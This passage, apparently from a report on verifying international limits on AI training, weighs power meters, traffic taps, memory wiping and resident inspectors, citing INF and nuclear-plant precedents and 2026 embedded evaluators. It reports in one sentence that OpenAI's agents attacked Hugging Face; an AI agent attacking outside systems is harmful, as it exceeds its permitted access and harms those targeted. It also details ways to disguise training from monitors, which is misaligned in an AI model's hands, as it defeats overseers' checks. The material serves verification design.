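Adding a rule to check for the dip during the update raised detection of the hardest disguise in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a host that used them for months would lose far more time than by pausing for inspectors.

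Kimpson's results are especially relevant to runs that pause, because he left the probe recording for hours and hid periods of training inside permitted work. The program detected all 188 periods, typically within three seconds, though the shortest lasted only about five seconds. A host that stopped training when inspectors announced a visit would have been caught weeks earlier.

The approach depends on an accurate recording of the declared work, which the verifier has to make on the host's chips. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level. The program then missed one type of disguised training completely and raised no extra alarms to reveal the problem. It still recognised ordinary training, so a test with a known training job would not have revealed the problem either. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs on the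 chips while they record.

False alarms would also be a problem at scale. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to establish a reliable rate, but if each of ten thousand chips produced them that often, the verifier would receive about 27,000 a day. It would have to look for simultaneous alarms from many chips, which a large run would produce.

### One meter for the whole building

A meter on the main power supply would be simpler to install and guard than ten thousand probes. During a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then all exchange results, so the power use of the whole building rises and falls about once a second. This pattern should be visible at the meter.

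*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated power data. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so methods that look for a fixed frequency soon lose it. The paper instead used a technique from sonar that follows a drifting tone. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so ordinary billing data, which often has one reading every 15 minutes, is much too slow.

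Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well. In that one, the operator varied the amount of work in each training step so much that the rhythm disappeared. The most effective version of this disguise hid the run in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection test still caught 87 percent of the runs disguised this way, but it would probably have missed nearly all the others however long the meter ran.

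This disguise made the model learn less from each operation, though it did not slow the chips. In a small experiment with real training, training with the best version took 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality. At that rate, the illustrative 100-day run would take 193 days. If visits came every 30 days on average and each had a 20 percent chance of finding traces, the verifier's chance of catching the run would rise from 49 percent to 72 percent, even if the meter never detected it.

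The researchers had no measurements from a real data center, and they designed the simulated customer traffic themselves. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and a data center might install them anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. The method also detects a rhythm, not training itself, so some permitted jobs that process large batches of requests could trigger it. If the host has declared a permitted training run, the meter will show the expected rhythm but not whether the chips are doing that run or another one.

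### How much computing a meter can miss

An agreement with a compute threshold also requires knowing how much computing took place, and power is a poor measure of this. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the speed of the chip, all of which the host controls. A host could run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saved for hidden work, so that the total would still look normal.

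Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this margin on NVIDIA A100 chips. They express it as

β = largest hidden computation the meter cannot rule out ÷ the machine's full capacity

In the worst case, β was 1.16, meaning the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. This is a theoretical limit, but in an actual test, work equal to 0.41 of capacity was hidden without changing the total energy used.

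The margin shrinks if the verifier knows more. Repeating the declared work on its own hardware would lower β to about 0.34 if the verifier also knew how fast the host's chips were running, but there is no usable method for finding that out yet. With further assumptions about what the hidden work looks like, β falls to 0.059. But if that figure applied to ten thousand chips that each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, the host could still hide about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, half of a 10²⁵ threshold.

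Power readings are therefore more useful for identifying what kind of work ran than for counting its operations. To check the total, the verifier needs a way to test the host's claims about individual jobs.

### Copying the traffic

Cankaya's design addresses this by recording everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. Its central component is an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that divides the light in a cable into two identical copies. It contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it. The process has five steps:

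1. The two sides agree on a perimeter around some of the host's servers. All communication with the outside has to pass through monitored cables.
2. A splitter sends a copy of the traffic to a simple device called a tap, which calculates a hash of each slice of data. The tap has no software that anyone could reprogram.
3. Only the hashes go to the verifier. Another splitter gives the host a copy of the tap's output, so that it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
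4. The host keeps the original data and a list of what each slice contains.
5. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The host feeds the matching data into isolated computers inside the data center, which repeat the calculation and compare the result with the original output.

At least three separate computers do this last step, including one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. A result leaves the room only if all of them agree. If the host cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the calculation gives a different result, the cause could be a false statement or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

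A small sample is enough, as with the random checks of chips described earlier. If 300 randomly chosen calculations all prove correct, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all the calculations are false. With 3,000, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many requests the data center handled.

Pausing a run does not change the hashes the verifier already holds. The host could still train a model inside the perimeter, but it would have to bring in the data and take out the result. For the illustrative run, that is about 23 TB of training data and 2 TB of finished weights. If customer requests do not explain this traffic, random tests should eventually expose it. The host could try to carry the model out on a hard drive, so the design also requires someone to watch who enters and leaves and which machines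 they touch.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and others, describes the tap in more detail. The device also has to remove messages hidden in the timing of the signals and in the address labels on the data, since recalculating the content would not reveal them.

### Why serving is easier to check than training

To test an answer that a model gave a customer, the verifier needs only the request, the answer, the model and a few details about the software. A request with a million tokens takes up about 4 megabytes. A group of a few hundred chips can hold and run a complete model on its own, so the perimeter can be small and little traffic crosses it.

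Training has no such natural units, because each step continues from the state left by the one before. To repeat a single step of the illustrative run, the isolated computers would need at least 175 H100 chips just to hold that state. The chips in a large run also exchange results constantly, so the perimeter would have to enclose the entire cluster, or the verifier would have to tap the internal network. Cankaya expects that tapping the network would require random sampling because it carries so much data.

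The repeated calculation must also match the original exactly. Cankaya argues that software for serving models is already mostly predictable, and that the host only has to record settings such as how many requests it processed together. A critic of his draft accepted this for serving but considered training much harder, because one unpredictable component anywhere in the system spoils the comparison. OPEN-1B has shown that exact repetition is possible for a small model whose developers planned for it from the start. Cankaya suggests beginning with serving and examining finished models until methods for training are ready.

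A check on serving would still help enforce a ban on undeclared training, because a host that claimed its chips had been answering customers would have to show real requests and answers that account for the chips' work.

### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project, an American research group, has proposed similar methods in Plan A of its AI 2040 project. One aim is to let monitored chips serve models but make training on them impractical. The plan combines limits on bandwidth, regular wiping of memory, and taps with repeated calculations.

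Limiting bandwidth would start with removing the fast network that connects the racks, leaving only connections just fast enough for requests and answers. A rack that serves language models probably needs only a few megabytes per second, so the limit might be 10 megabytes per second. At that rate, a rack would take about 28 hours to send one update of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, while ordinary training requires an update every few seconds.

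Low-communication training would weaken this limit too. The illustrative model's compressed update, calculated earlier as 27 gigabytes, takes 46 minutes to send. If the racks trained for 20 minutes between updates, the run would take roughly three times as long as normal. It would also face roughly three times as many inspections, but a patient state could accept that. Nobody has publicly trained a model of this size this way across hundreds of racks, so the real slowdown could be much greater.

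Memory wiping is meant to close this gap. A rack would regularly have to fill its memory with random data from the verifier, erasing any partly trained model, and prove that it had done so. It could then load only approved files. But in an early test by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 TB of storage untouched. Most of the delay comes from the built-in drives. Cankaya estimates that wiping working memory alone would take tens of minutes, so racks without drives would be much more practical.

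Repeating a calculation confirms only that a program produced the output, so reviewers of the plan have asked how it would show that the program was not training a model. The proposed answer is a list of approved models and software for serving them, with anything else counting as a violation. This is simple to check, but somebody has to approve every software update, and developers make them often.

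Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the host prove a calculation is correct without revealing the data, could eventually replace the isolated computers. They are still very slow. In one system that Cankaya cites, a proof for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one A100. But the host would only have to prove a random sample of answers, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. He estimates that 100 chips producing such proofs for a fleet of 200,000 could establish each day that less than 0.03 percent of the answers were false.

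Prototypes are at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot system that combines taps and repeated calculations on a rack of H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment on H100 servers and publishes its failures and successes. The article gives no results from either.

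### What inspectors would look for

If the instruments worked, inspectors would no longer need to arrive during a training run, because the power record and the hashes would cover the weeks before the visit. Their job would be to check that nobody had interfered with the instruments and to compare the records with the host's declarations.

Inspectors could open a random selection of seals and meters, look for gaps in the recordings, and run a known job to see whether the meter measures it correctly. Cankaya wants the splitters and other optical parts to be easy to replace, so that inspectors can take some to a laboratory. Inspectors could also pick several days of declared jobs from the job mailbox and check whether they match the power use and traffic on those days.

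Short notice and random dates would regain much of their value if inspectors checked seals and meters. A host can stop a training run in minutes, but if it has rewired a meter or replaced a seal, it has to restore the device physically, and the restored version may still differ from the original. These checks would work much like the random seal checks at German fuel stores, where the evidence also persists until inspectors arrive.

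Technical faults would still cause disputes. A failed comparison might be the result of cheating, a software error or a flipped bit in memory. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will not last long, but if it dismisses them all, a host can hide a violation among them. Before the system starts, the two sides would have to test how often comparisons fail without cheating and agree on a failure rate above which the host must give access to more of its data. The host's best strategy might then be to keep failures just below that rate, so the threshold would limit hidden work but not prevent it.

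### Tampering, secrets and installation

A state that supplies a tap or meter could build a hidden function into it. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He concludes that rival states should each use their own devices and compare the outputs, rather than try to build a chip that both trust. The glass components would be the only parts that both sides had to trust. An attacker would then have to defeat several independently built devices at once, though it could practise on copies at home.

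Hosts will worry that the instruments reveal trade secrets. The risk depends on what the instruments measure. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the structure and weights of models and even parts of users' text. A meter that reads the power of a whole building twice a second reveals much less than a probe that reads one chip ten million times a second, but the fast probe is better at detecting disguised workloads. Giving the verifier only the classification, and not the recording, would reduce the risk if the host could trust the device that produces the classification.

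The isolated computers hold the most sensitive data. At one kilobit per second, a hidden channel would take more than 250 years to leak a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, but only about half a minute to leak a four-kilobyte description of a new training method. Leaks of such methods would probably matter more to leading developers than the theft of a model, and they would be hard to prove.

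Seals, cameras and power meters are available now, but other instruments would take longer to install. Cankaya wants the complete system to be ready within weeks or months, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and preferably less than 1 percent. However, no one has yet built a filter for hidden messages that works without software, engineers are still testing whether splitters work on the fastest connections, and it is unclear how to install and power the taps securely. If the rollout took a year, a host could complete three 100-day runs before it was finished. Until the system was in place, the verifier would have to rely on visits, preserved records and staff.

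The instruments also record nothing about chips they are not connected to. Cankaya leaves undeclared data centers out of his design and considers them mainly a political problem. One reader of his draft warned that expensive monitoring would drive both honest and forbidden work to unmonitored machines. The AI 2040 plan estimates that, at best, about 0.1 percent of the world's computing power would remain unmonitored. Epoch AI counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents, so 0.1 percent would be about 15,700, more than the illustrative run needs.

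## Inspectors who stay on site

Visiting inspectors have to travel to a data center, which gives the host hours or days of warning. Inspectors who work on the site every day only have to walk from their office to the machines, so the host gets minutes of warning.

Even when inspectors stay on site, the host may get a few minutes' warning, and that may be enough to pause a training run. A prepared host can stop a run in seconds if it accepts losing the work since the last save. The largest sites have several buildings with locked halls, and if an inspector needs an escort to enter one, the request warns the host. Engineers can also stop a job over the network from another city, and an inspector standing among the racks sees much the same thing whichever job is running. A permanent view of the scheduling software would remove the warning, but the inspector would see only what the host's software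 displays.

Frequent rounds would still make pausing slow and risky for the host. Suppose inspectors walk through the halls at unpredictable times, four times a day on average, and each time the host halts its run for an hour and takes another half hour to restart it. The host loses about a quarter of its time, so the illustrative 100-day run takes 133 days and has to stay hidden through about 530 rounds. If the host makes a mistake that exposes the run on one round in 200, the inspectors have a 93 percent chance of catching the run. The host would probably give up pausing and disguise the run as permitted work. Inspectors would then need to be able to recognise training, and arriving quickly would matter less.

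### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's missile plants under the INF Treaty. Neither country had accepted round-the-clock inspection of its arms factories before, according to the official inspection history published by the Federation of American Scientists. American inspectors watched a plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

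The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), and the right lasted for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter, watch the exits and examine railcars leaving the plant. At Magna they also had gate switches, traffic lights and closed-circuit television. They checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. They could not enter the plant itself, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

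Nearly every right was reciprocal, so each side knew that how it treated foreign inspectors would affect how its own were treated abroad. The host built the inspectors' permanent housing and the inspecting country paid for it.

The INF inspectors never went inside the missile factory. They could do their job from outside because a missile is large and has to leave through a gate. A forbidden training run can finish without anything large leaving the data center, and the 2 TB of finished weights can be sent out over a cable. Inspectors at the data center's gate could make sure that no chips left, but they would have to work inside to learn what the chips were doing.

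The treaty's later history also shows the limits of watching one plant. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with another missile, the 9M729. To support the charge, it gave Russia the names of companies that helped make the missile and the coordinates of its tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The right to monitor Votkinsk had expired in 2001, and inspectors at its gate could not have seen work at other sites anyway.

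### Residents at nuclear power plants

Civilian regulators give their resident inspectors much more access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two at each operating nuclear power plant. They have offices on site, read control room logs, attend planning meetings and watch tests and repairs. Specialists from elsewhere in the agency visit to examine particular subjects in more depth.

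Federal rules give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees once they have passed the identity and safety checks. The rules also forbid staff to tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. An AI agreement could copy this ban, but it would be hard to enforce because the host's staff could send a silent message.

Two people working 40 hours a week cover less than half of the week's 168 hours, so resident inspectors check only a sample of the plant's work. That is enough for most safety problems, because a worn pump or a badly written procedure will usually still be there after a weekend, but a training run may have stopped by then. The residents also work for the plant's own government, which can fine the operator or shut the reactor down.

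### The evaluators of 2026

AI companies have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators access like an employee's.

By mid-October, Anthropic had given office space, company computers and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's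 approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) named four evaluators for the company's own pilot program. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table gives the main published terms at both companies.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
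|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against human control | Agreed models and periods; only employees OpenAI has authorised |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
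| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the team; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of these teams is responsible for finding hidden runs. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a run the company has already identified, and a model from an undeclared run would not be among those that OpenAI and Apollo agreed to examine. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

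Limited access to staff is another weakness. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. In October the company had dismissed three employees over their handling of sensitive information, and two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account.

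Treaty inspectors serving a rival state would have to establish how much computing the host had used and for what, whereas evaluators mainly study how a company's models behave. A company chooses its evaluators and can give them less access the next year, but a host could not withdraw the inspectors' treaty rights without a visible breach. However, the host's government might be helping to hide a violation.

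Rival governments could still adopt some of the evaluators' terms. Transluce will publicly report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. A treaty inspectorate could do the same, so other states would know when a host had kept inspectors out of a room.

### The case for whole-lab inspection

In the AI Frontiers article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that resident inspectors could verify limits on AI development without new technology. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

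Choussat and Khoja argue that AI companies already keep most of the records inspectors need. Companies log their experiments and computing jobs, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to Choussat and Khoja. Inspectors would need only permission to read this material. They could use AI systems to search it for possible violations, then question employees and examine the hardware. Choussat and Khoja conclude that hiding an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult.

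Keeping inspectors on site is a good way to counter pausing, because the job records, code changes and messages from earlier weeks remain even if a host stops a run when an inspector approaches. To hide them, the host would have to organise the whole project outside the company's normal systems. That would be hard for a company acting without its government's knowledge, because ordinary employees would notice missing colleagues and chips.

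A state has more ways to hide work from inspectors. It could set up a separate team with its own network and decide which systems the inspectors could read. Giving inspectors read-only access would not stop the host from changing the logs, so inspectors would have to compare the logs with meters and traffic records that the host did not control.

### Finding and keeping enough inspectors

The volume of material is a serious problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated at the company for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent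 researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's six people at Anthropic would use most of their capacity just to keep up.

Looking for a large training run is easier than investigating what thousands of AI agents did and why. Inspectors can start with the jobs that use the most chips, as Choussat and Khoja suggest. A company with 100,000 chips can run at most ten jobs of 10,000 chips at once, so a small team could examine all of them. The team would also have to check whether groups of smaller jobs were parts of one large training run.

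Staffing the sites takes more people than reading the records. Keeping one post occupied day and night requires 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or about five allowing for leave and illness. Two posts at each of a host's ten data centers would therefore require 100 inspectors. At the same rate, the estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide would require 1,000 to 10,000 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280. Fewer may be needed, because only some of these data centers have advanced AI chips.

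Many of these people could earn far more elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. Paying all 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, slightly less than the computing for the illustrative run would cost at the H100 contract price. Governments could afford this. Not every post needs a frontier engineer, because checking seals or watching a gate takes different training from reading code.

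Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment drives experienced staff away. People who work together for years may become reluctant to accuse each other, which is a good reason to limit how long an inspector stays at one site. An AI inspectorate could do this by moving inspectors between sites without ending their employment.

Money can compromise inspectors in other ways. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. A rival government would pay its own inspectors, which would remove this conflict. The host could still offer them bribes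 or a well-paid job after their posting, so the agreement would need a waiting period before they could work for a company they had inspected.

### Secrets and hidden sites

Permanent access would give a rival many more opportunities for espionage than a short visit would. Choussat and Khoja think this would matter little, because employees already move between companies and states can already steal AI secrets through insiders and cyberattacks. They may be right that many secrets will leak eventually. But a resident inspector could read the company's messages with permission every day for years, while a spy has to find the right file and get it out unnoticed.

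The companies' behaviour suggests that they would resist. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, an evaluator it chose. Treaty inspectors would need at least part of that information, the number of parameters, to calculate how many operations a run used.

Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one protection under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. At a data center, such an observer would learn which records had made an inspector suspicious and could warn the people running a forbidden job.

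Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden sites by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing at known projects. Satellite images and electricity use would be a further check. But the sales records, like any chip inventory, would have to be nearly complete. Resident inspectors could help a little by noticing that skilled engineers had disappeared from a declared site for months, though they could not establish where the engineers had gone.

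### What people add to instruments

A meter can record that a large job stopped at three in the morning, but not why. A resident inspector can ask the engineer on duty within minutes, see the failed part and compare the explanation with the repair log. A false explanation is harder to prepare in that time than in the days before a visiting team arrives.

Resident inspectors would make alarms much easier to investigate. If teams at 100 sites shared the 365 false alarms a year from the earlier example, each would investigate fewer than four a year. If an alarm seemed serious, the inspectors could copy and seal the relevant logs at once. They could also replace seals after repairs, so that broken ones did not pile up between monthly visits.

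Regular interviews may be even more valuable. METR has proposed that AI developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. Resident inspectors could make such interviews routine, which would help protect anyone who reported something. The inspectors would also learn how each team usually works, so they could ask, for example, why a team that normally trains models had recorded its work as customer service for five weeks. Engineers might lie, especially if their government treated an honest answer as treason, but they would have to tell the same story every time an inspector asked.
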